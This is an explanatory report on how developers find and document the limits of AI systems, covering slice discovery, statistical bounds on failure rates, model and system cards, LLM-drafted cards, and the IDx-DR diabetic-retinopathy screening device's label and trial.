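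The model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases. The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the tube, so it performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on a diagnosis.

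Looking through errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal a hidden slice only if somebody notices the pattern. Another method is to choose the subgroups in advance and label them all. On a set of hip X-rays, this showed that a model which caught 98.1% of fractures overall caught 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the second figure is rough. Labelling takes a specialist a long time, and it can't reveal a subgroup that the specialist didn't think of.

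Recorded details such as age and sex are easier to use, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the details developers have available. For instance, a system may fail because of a poor scan setting that appears nowhere in the patient's record.

### Letting an algorithm look

Slice discovery algorithms try to find weak slices without labels for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a simple one on the collapsed lungs:

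1. Run the model on every test image of a collapsed lung and save the list of numbers that it computes just before its final answer. Images that the model treats as similar have similar lists.
2. Group the images by these lists with k-means, a standard method that puts each image in the group whose average is nearest. Do this four times, for two, three, four and five groups.
3. Each time, ignore groups of 100 images or fewer, and pick the two remaining groups whose error rates differ most.
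4. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose averages lie furthest apart, and have a person look at the images.

In the high-error group, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have a good chance of spotting the difference. The same search was of little use on X-rays of arms and legs. Metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, even though the model performed well above its average on images with implants.

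In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured how often such algorithms succeed. They set up 1,235 trials on photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak slice for the algorithm to find. Earlier methods found the slice in at most 23% of trials. The researchers' own method, Domino, found it in 36%. Domino represents images with a separate model trained on pictures and text together, groups them by content and type of error, and generates a phrase to describe each group. The researchers warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. This warning seems right, because Domino missed the slice in nearly two thirds of trials.

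Using a separate model matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a problem with grouping images by a model's own internal numbers. Training pushes the model to ignore irrelevant differences, such as scanner settings, so if those differences still cause errors, the numbers may barely reflect them. Eyuboglu and colleagues' results on photographs are consistent with this, as the tested model's own numbers gave clearly worse results than two outside representations.

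Even these success rates come from tests on slices that people already knew about. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm, uses a common score that takes the ten most typical images in each discovered slice and counts how many belong to the known slice. A discovered slice can get a perfect score even if many of its other images don't belong to the known slice, so the paper adds a measure that covers the whole discovered slice.

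### When a convincing pattern is wrong

A developer also has to describe the discovered slice in words, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) found the most trouble at this step. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Each student described where the model seemed weak. The researchers then collected other images that fitted the description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object.

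They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another algorithm, PlaneSpot. Descriptions based on a random selection of the model's errors were correct 35% of the time, and only Domino did clearly better. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

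Descriptions that fitted nearly every image in a group were no more likely to be correct than the others. The researchers suspect that this comes from how the algorithms work. An algorithm that searches for errors may return 20 photographs of giraffes behind trees, all of which the model missed, and leave out hundreds of similar photographs in which it found the giraffe. A developer who wrote "does not detect giraffes behind trees" on that evidence would exclude a use that works.

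Chance also produces false patterns. If a developer compares error rates for 40 unrelated conditions and accepts any difference that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, about two will pass even if the model performs equally well under all of them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a safeguard called JANUS. The auditor lists the conditions before looking at the errors, then splits the examples in two. On one half, the auditor shuffles the condition labels many times to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keeps only conditions whose differences stand out from those produced by shuffling. On the other half, the difference must point the same way and reach a minimum fixed beforehand, which was ten percentage points in the paper's tests.

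They tried this on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 160 questions about linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest, and JANUS confirmed the difference. JANUS confirmed no differences on samples from two public benchmarks, even though the model got many of the questions wrong. This is weak evidence that no differences exist, because in simulations with samples the size of the table test, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point difference only 3.3% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. An audit of this size can confirm a very large weakness, but it would usually miss a ten-point one, which could matter a great deal to a lender or a hospital.

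### Right once and right every time

The models in most of these experiments are now old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

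The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family of question variations. But when a model had to answer every variation correctly on every try to pass a family, the five passed 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%.

If each of the 16 answers (four tries at four questions) had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Developers can describe such clusters in documentation, which they couldn't do with random errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the largest types as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image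 (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text, so "use the slower mode" would be poor advice to include with the limitation.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling (what it can do at least once in several attempts) from its floor (what it does every time). In a comparison of 12 of the models, the ceilings were nearly identical, at 98.5% to 100% of families, while the floors ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The single-try figure is the relevant one for someone who asks one question and checks the answer. The floor matters more in automated work, where small error rates build up. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 23-step job fails more than half the time.

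None of these figures measures the failure rate on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing easy-looking questions that models had already got wrong is a sensible way to search for edge cases, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

### What a clean result is worth

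All three commercial services in the CheckList study passed a basic fairness test by correctly classifying sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues say this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test includes more cases.

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases of a certain kind. The probability that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

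(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a bank has lent to 60 seasonal workers and none has defaulted, the 95% upper bound on their default rate is about 3/60, or 5%. Salaried borrowers in the earlier example defaulted at a rate of 4.1%, so 60 loans without a default are not enough to show that seasonal workers are as safe to lend to. If two of the 60 had defaulted, the upper bound would be about 10%.

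To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 cases with no failures, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. This is hard for rare conditions. If one applicant in 200 is a seasonal worker, the bank would have to wait for 60,000 applications to see 300 seasonal workers, so the bank is better off seeking them out.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet later. Sixty seasonal workers at one ski resort may all repay their loans in a snowy winter but struggle in a mild one. Template tests have the same weakness. Five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns make 1,000 sentences, but they all share one structure, so passing them is weak evidence of how a model will handle a long complaint from an angry customer.

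### From results to a stated boundary

A developer can turn such tests into a statement of limits in four steps. In a fictional example with invented figures, an airline wants to use a sentiment model to pick out complaints so that staff can answer them first. A failure is a complaint that the model misses.

The airline first lists conditions that might cause trouble. The CheckList abilities are a good start, and the staff who answer the messages will know of others. A slice discovery algorithm may add a few, which the airline should treat as guesses until it has tested them on new messages.

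The next step is to build or collect test cases for each condition. Templates can quickly produce cases that test negation, but long, rambling complaints have to be collected from real examples. Some cases should stay hidden from the people who improve the model, because passing a test means little once they have tuned the model on it. Partly for this reason, according to Rojas, Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam private.

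The airline sets its pass mark before running any tests. It can accept missing 5% of complaints, but would rather have staff read the messages than miss 20%. It should base these numbers on the cost of a failure, as the bank did with its break-even default rate. If the airline waited for the results, a miss rate of 6.5% would probably look acceptable.

Finally, it sorts the conditions by calculating a range for each one's true miss rate, with a 95% bound at either end. A condition is supported if the whole range is below 5%, and limited if the whole range is between 5% and 20%. It is excluded if the range starts above 5% and reaches 20% or higher. If 5% falls inside the range, the airline has too little evidence and treats the condition as untested.

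| Condition | Complaints tested | Missed | Range for true miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to 200 words | 400 | 8 | 1% to 4% | Supported |
| English, over 200 words | 400 | 40 | 8% to 13% | Limited |
| Negation at the end of a sentence | 200 | 120 | 54% to 66% | Excluded |
| Spanish | 40 | 0 | 0% to 7% | Untested |
| Complaint visible only in an attached photo | 0 | – | – | Untested |

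Spanish still counts as untested despite its perfect score, because 40 cases can't rule out a miss rate of 7%. Another 20 cases without a miss would be enough to count it as tested. The long messages need an instruction as well as a label, for instance that staff should skim any that the model rates as neutral.

The excluded condition is the hardest to detect. Software can measure a message's length and recognise Spanish, but it can't easily tell that a sentence ends in a negation that reverses its meaning, and staff would have to read the message to find out. The airline could send a person every message that contains "but" followed by a negative word, and check how many of the 120 missed complaints this would have caught. If it would have caught too few, listing the condition as excluded doesn't protect anyone, and the airline has to improve the model or narrow its use to something it can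 check.

### The list is never complete

One objection is that nobody can list every edge case, and the evidence above supports it. Microsoft's experienced team found new faults in an afternoon, and the best algorithm in the Domino study missed most of the slices it was meant to find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that new treatments and unfamiliar diseases can make a list of subgroups out of date. Conditions also combine, so twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs and more than a million full combinations. A model may handle typos and Spanish separately but fail on misspelt Spanish.

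The usual reply is that a list of edge cases doesn't have to be complete if it says which conditions are untested. A deployer who reads "Spanish: untested" can run a trial, send Spanish messages to staff or buy a different system. If the document doesn't mention Spanish, the deployer may well assume that the system works in Spanish. The entry also stops a developer from claiming that the system supports Spanish because 40 cases happened to go well.

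This reply is convincing for conditions that somebody has thought of, but weaker for the rest. A developer can and should add that everything not on the list is untested, but this helps only readers who can recognise that their case is not on the list. A doctor with an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung would have seen an ordinary patient with the condition the model was built to detect, and would have had no reason to look for an entry about drains.

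A random sample of real cases gives some protection against conditions that nobody has thought of, because it includes them about as often as they occur in use. Suppose experts check the system's output on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, serious failures of every kind together probably affect fewer than one case in 1,000, so an unlisted condition on which the system always fails is probably at least that rare. The developer can state this figure without knowing what the condition is. There could still be up to 1,000 serious failures in a million cases, possibly all among the same small group of people, so the developer also needs to give users a way to report failures and to add what they report to the list.

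## Model cards: the template and what developers write in it

Once a developer has sorted its test results into supported, limited, excluded and untested conditions, it has to publish them where users will look. For publicly shared models, that is usually a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model. They pointed out that people had discovered serious errors in commercial systems only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found, for example, that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, supply datasheets that report how a part performs under different test conditions.

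### The nine sections

The template begins with model details, such as the developer, date and version, followed by intended use. The third section, factors, lists the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance. Sections on metrics, evaluation data and training data follow. The quantitative analyses then report results separately for each factor. The last two sections cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

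The intended-use section has fields for the main uses, the main users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope field from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another limits a classifier to black-and-white images and points to a different model for colour images.

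*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the model card's field for unsuitable uses as covering only those that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. This makes the field manageable to fill in, since no developer could list every unsuitable use. For example, the developer of an app that identifies mushrooms should mention using it to decide which ones are safe to eat, but can leave out using it to identify birds.

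In the factors section, the developer is supposed to list the factors that could matter and the ones they tested, and explain why the two lists differ. An honest account would show readers which conditions are untested.

### The two example cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in the template for two models. The first detects smiles in photographs. It is intended for fun applications such as adding cartoon smiles, for describing pictures to blind people, and for finding smiling photos automatically. The card rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. From that reason, readers can work out other exclusions, such as measuring whether customers are happy.

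The card is less helpful about a weakness that the tests found. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The researchers conclude in the paper's main text that the model may not suit a diverse audience, but the card's intended-use section mentions only that the model is particularly intended for younger audiences. The card shows the result for older men in a chart, where someone building a photo album for a retirement home could easily miss it. The card states openly that the researchers did not test the effects of skin type, camera or lighting, because the dataset had no labels for them.

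The second card covers a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its developer, Jigsaw, intended it to help human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. The card excludes fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. Both exclusions are decision boundaries. Software can hardly enforce them, but a website's managers know whether a person reads the flagged comments. The card gives no reason for either exclusion and no error rate that would help a manager decide how much human review is enough.

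This card also compares version 1 of the model, which performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with version 5, which did much better. Limitations can change between versions, so an old card can list problems that have since been fixed or omit new ones.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

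### What developers fill in

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mitchell later went to work there, and the site adopted the format. Its template has sections for risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of cards, an evaluation section in 15.4% and a limitations section in 17.4%. Counting the models without cards, only about one in 13 had a limitations section. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling.

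Cards for the 100 most downloaded models included limitations more often, at 39%. When developers described uses, they mostly wrote about what the model was for. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

Later studies found the same imbalance. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read ten cards: five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending in early 2025. Almost all described intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few did so in depth. They also counted 97 different headings for usage information, so readers may have trouble finding the limits.

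In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) looked for good model cards among those of the 1,000 most popular models. They kept 48, each with at least 1,000 words of description and no two from the same organisation. All 48 gave an intended use, but 19 named no out-of-scope use.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded general-purpose models that anyone can run on their own computers. Nearly all had a card, and about three quarters of the cards contained some safety information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool that turns information about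 a model into a standard inventory. The tool recorded technical limitations for 16.7% of 97,940 models and an intended use for none. The absence of intended uses probably reflects how the tool reads cards, so the figure for limitations may be too low as well.

| Audit | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
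| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | Limitations section | 39% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Out-of-scope uses | about 60% |
| Toma and colleagues | 48 long cards of popular models | Out-of-scope uses | 60% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
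| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded open models | Any safety information | 75.2% |

These figures differ partly because the samples differ and partly because the researchers accepted different things as a limitations section, so the differences are not good evidence that cards have improved since 2022. A keyword search can miss a limitation under an unusual heading, but it also counts a single vague sentence as a limitations section.

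A model's popularity doesn't reliably indicate whether its card covers safety. *Learning From the Best* compared the top 10% of models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models' cards were about twice as long. But Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between downloads and the amount of safety-related text within their top 500 models; the amount was more closely related to who had developed the model.

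### An experiment with 42 cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

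effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for the other models).

The first 26 cards had no visible effect, as downloads rose 2.2% for those models and 2.4% for the comparison group. A week later the team added the other 16 cards, and downloads of those models rose 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't obviously explain why the batches differed. With so few models, the evidence that cards increase downloads is weak.

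Downloads fell in neither batch of the experiment, which gives some reassurance to developers who worry that a frank card will drive users away. But the new cards also explained what the models did and how to run them, which could have attracted enough users to offset any the limitations put off. Download counts also don't show whether people kept to the intended uses.

### Two sentences from real cards

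Liang and colleagues quote typical sentences from limitations sections. One card for a text-summarisation model warns that information at the end of a passage "longer than 1024 tokens" may be missing from the summary. Another states that the model is limited by its training data and "may not generalize well for all use cases".

A user can check the first limit before running the model, because software can count tokens. The limit of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, so someone summarising a ten-page contract knows that the model may ignore a cancellation clause on the last page. The developer could list this limit as an out-of-scope use by writing, "Do not use on texts over 1,024 tokens. Split them into shorter parts first." The application could also refuse longer texts.

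The second sentence is true of every model. It names no use that a reader could avoid, and no test result could prove it wrong. To improve it, the developer would have to name a use and measure how well the model performs at it. The developer of a third card does part of this by warning that the model was trained mainly on biomedical text and may do worse in other fields. A lawyer can tell that this applies to contracts, but not whether the model makes slightly more errors on them or is useless for them.

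### Why the field stays empty

Developers rarely face consequences for leaving the field blank. Mamirov and colleagues point out that most AI documentation is voluntary, that good documentation takes staff time, and that regulators have no practical way to check it on a large scale. A US rule did make such fields compulsory in some health software, but it was repealed. Scientists also tend to play down the limitations of their work, as Liang and colleagues note, but their papers, unlike model cards, usually have to get past reviewers who can object.

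Competition also discourages developers from disclosing failures. A developer who writes "fails on 8% of long messages" may lose users to a rival who has the same problem but doesn't mention it. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat model cards as marketing, since the cards they read focused on capabilities and covered risks superficially. A detailed list of failures may indicate a more careful developer, but a hurried buyer could easily think it indicates a worse model.

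Often, the developer also has nothing specific to write about limitations. It can fill in the training section from its own files, but giving a limitation with a failure rate requires new tests on cases where the model might fail. Of the 48 long cards in Toma and colleagues' sample, 27 did not state which factors the developer had tested. Each card in the download experiment took 40 minutes to write, but the fictional bank had to lend $12 million and wait a year to learn its model's default rate for self-employed borrowers.

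Only 639 of the 32,111 cards in the 2022 survey had a section on environmental impact, and the software that trained the model wrote about 85% of those sections. Developers may fill in a section more often when a tool writes it for them. *Learning From the Best* suggests that sharing platforms could check automatically for missing sections on limitations and intended use. This would take little effort, but if the check accepted any text, developers would probably write more sentences like "may not generalize well for all use cases".

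Finally, the developer of a public model seldom meets its users. The bank knew its applicants and could stop its own staff from scoring freelancers. But someone who downloads a language model can retrain it on medical notes, compress it to run on a phone and pass it on to a hospital. Each change may create limitations that the original developer could not test for. Chae and colleagues note that developers of such models often have no practical way to detect what others do with them.

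The card also has little legal force. Only 21.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the developer forbids. Most of the 500 came with permissive licences, some of which grant broad rights to use and modify the model, so a warning in the card is only advice. The researchers propose combining a more detailed safety card with a standard use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. That could give developers grounds to act against misuse, but they would still have to find out about it.

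### Documenting the whole product

The bank used a question on its application form to keep its model from scoring freelancers. A card about the model alone would leave out the form, even though the form determines who gets a score. System cards are meant to solve this by documenting the whole product, including its interface, data sources, filters and human checks.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, which rests on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not just in the model. The paper compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. It describes a system card as covering the product's intended and prohibited uses, its model and data, its test results, and its limitations and known biases. A company that reads about a weakness can add a safeguard, such as having a person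 approve certain outputs.

Meta has published 22 system cards for products including the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and aims to make them readable for ordinary users. Microsoft publishes similar documents called Transparency Notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their leading models. These documents have no common format, which makes products hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues also find that many system cards are too general to act on and that others are incomplete.

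Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving every known safety hazard an identification number, as security researchers already do for software flaws. A deployer could then look up whether the developer had fixed a particular hazard. This would help keep the list of limits up to date, as long as people find and report the hazards.

A system card suits limits that depend on the whole product, such as the toxicity model's rule against fully automated moderation. Only a description of the product can show where the human moderator comes in. But a system card takes more work to write than a model card, and developers have the same reasons to leave out the awkward parts.

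### Cards drafted by language models

A language model can write model cards when developers won't. Toma and colleagues built a tool for this, MCGenie, and tried it on the 48 models in their sample. They removed each model's existing card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with any research paper about the model. Gemini had to fill in a standard template, cite a source for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

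A panel of language models then compared each section with the files it cited. The panel judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct and found one faulty section in most of the rest. About 60% of the errors were statements that didn't match their source, such as a wrong dataset size, and roughly 23% were guesses that the sources didn't support. The sources were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. The generated card for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper listed 80 frequency bands in the audio input, citing the paper, while the model's settings file listed 128.

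The 26 perfect cards are less impressive than they sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges of its own work, and the researchers did not check by hand whether the sections the judges marked as wrong were actually wrong. More importantly, a statement counts as "correct" if the files support it. If a paper claims a model works on every accent, a card that repeats the claim is counted as correct even if the model fails on half of them.

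The out-of-scope field was empty in 16 of the 48 generated cards, only slightly fewer than the 19 human-written cards that left it empty. Without the research papers, Gemini left the field empty for 19 of the 26 models that had a paper. Most of its information about limits had evidently come from experiments that people had already run and written up.

Toma and colleagues also asked an earlier version of Gemini to rearrange the human-written cards into the standard template without adding anything. It still made mistakes about the intended users in 15 of 48 cards, often by adding groups such as businesses and educators whom the developer had not mentioned. These additions widen the stated intended use, so a school could read that the model is meant for educators when its developer had only researchers in mind.

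In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 2,541 examples, in which language models write a card for a model or dataset from its research paper alone. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a tool designed to fill every field is more likely to make up a limit in the out-of-scope field. Language models also wrote the test's reference answers, and another model edited them. Two human experts gave samples of these answers average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5.

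While building the references, Zhang and colleagues compared drafts by three language models. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, but mostly because the sources contained little evidence on the subject. Agreement among models about a limitation is therefore a poor substitute for a test.

### Can a limitation be true if nobody tested for it?

Some limitations follow from a model's design. If a summariser's settings file caps the input at 1,024 tokens, a language model can read the file and correctly report that the summariser ignores any text past that limit. It can also report from the training data that a skin classifier was trained without pictures of children, but this supports only the statement "untested on children". Somebody has to measure the classifier's performance on children to find out whether it is worse, and by how much.

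A language model could still guess a limitation correctly. "May perform worse on older patients" is plausible for many medical systems and will often be true. But a wrong guess could exclude patients whom the system would have helped. And a guess about age would not have revealed that the X-ray model missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. No file recorded that weakness until people studied the model's errors, so a tool that only reads files could not have reported it.

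An invented limitation can be worse than an empty field, because a fluent paragraph about older patients suggests that somebody has tested the model on them, while a careful buyer can at least tell from a blank that the developer may not have looked. Each generated entry should therefore show its basis: a design file, a published test with its result, or no test. Toma and colleagues' instruction to write "Insufficient information" is a good start.

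The guesses are still useful before the card is written. The airline in the earlier example began by listing conditions that might cause trouble, and a language model could suggest dozens more in a few minutes, such as sarcasm, mixed languages or complaints written as questions. The airline would mark any untested conditions as such in the card.

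## An eye-screening device that lists who it must not be used on

Anyone who publishes a model card can leave the out-of-scope field blank. Makers of medical devices in the United States have less freedom, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new device's label together with the evidence behind it. One device reviewed this way is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which in April 2018 became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a doctor also interpreting the image.

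IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by high blood sugar. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), a reprint of the FDA's announcement. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes and send the pictures to a server. The software reports either "more than mild" retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or a negative result, in which case the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

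### The exclusions and their reasons

*Indications for Use*, the label from the device's maker, Digital Diagnostics, covers people aged 22 or over who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. It then lists contraindications, which are conditions that rule out using the device.

| Who the label excludes | Main reason |
|---|---|
| People with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct | They need an eye specialist at once, whatever a screening test would show |
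| Pregnant patients | Retinopathy can progress very fast in pregnancy, and the device is not meant to assess fast-moving disease |
| People who already have a diagnosis of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), severe retinopathy or certain other retinal diseases | They already need specialist care |
| People who have had retinal laser treatment, retinal surgery or eye injections | Treatment can change how the retina looks |
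| People who are unusually sensitive to light, including from medication | Photographing the eye could harm them |

The FDA's announcement gives the reason for excluding pregnant patients. The other reasons in the table are largely medical common sense, but the company also left these excluded groups out of its main trial, so the trial provides no evidence on how well the device works for them. This matters for patients who have had laser treatment, for example. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a different AI system did not recognise laser scars as a sign of retinopathy in eyes with no active disease. A system with that weakness could tell a patient with a history of serious disease to come back in a year.

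The label also warns that the device does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The result covered only retinopathy, but a patient could easily take it to mean their eyes were healthy.

Clinics may use the device only with the Topcon NW400 camera. Another model might produce different colours or contrast, or show less of the retina. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), describes a test in which three operators photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, the device gave the same result every time it could read the pictures. The test used two cameras, both NW400s, so it did not show how the device performs with other models. The company later adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption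 bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the separate trial it ran for that version at eight primary care sites.

The operators in the main trial had never photographed an eye. They had four hours of training on how to take the pictures, improve poor ones and submit them. The FDA listed operators failing to supply good enough images as one of the device's main risks, and it requires the maker to provide a training programme and test whether the training works.

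### The trial behind the label

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. The clinic's own staff used the device first, and then a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the device's result. Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a device result and an expert grade.

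| Experts' grade | Device positive | Device negative |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The device flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. Their statistical model, which corrected the specificity for this, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

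These figures exceed the targets of 85% and 82.5%, but passing the formal test only required ruling out values below 75% and 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. The device did flag all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

Because of the recruitment, about 24% of the 819 had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of the device's alarms were correct. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* summarises a later study in US primary care, where the disease was much rarer. The specificity was almost the same, at 89.2%, but only 27.5% of alarms (about 38 of 138) were correct. This drop is the effect of prevalence shift. A clinic that planned its specialist appointments around the trial's 73% would have referred many more healthy people than it expected.

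### How the device refuses to answer

According to the label, clinics should not submit poor photographs, and the software enforces this. Before checking for disease, it checks each photograph's focus, colour balance, exposure and view of the retina. In the trial, the operator had three attempts to get four acceptable photographs. If these failed, the patient received eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator had three more attempts. If those also failed, the device reported "insufficient quality" instead of a disease result.

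The experts could grade 852 participants, and the device gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). Of the other 33, ten (30%) had more than mild retinopathy. That rate is at least as high as among participants who got a result, so a missing result is not a sign that a patient's eyes are healthy. The label therefore includes an instruction for clinics to retest these patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

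Refusals are more common in some groups of patients than in others. 73 participants had no usable comparison because the device or the experts could not produce a result. Nearly half of them had a clouded lens or one the experts could not grade, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but the gap between the two shares is more than three standard errors.

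### Coverage and error

Two figures describe a system that can abstain:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

error rate on answered cases = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

In the trial, coverage was 96.1% and the error rate was 11.0% (90/819). A developer can usually lower the error rate by refusing more of the difficult cases. Suppose a device screens 1,000 people. It is wrong for 4% of the 700 people with sharp photographs, 10% of the 200 with slightly blurred ones, and 35% of the 100 with badly blurred ones.

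| Photographs accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83 | 8.3% |
| Sharp and slightly blurred | 90% | 48 | 5.3% |
| Sharp only | 70% | 28 | 4.0% |

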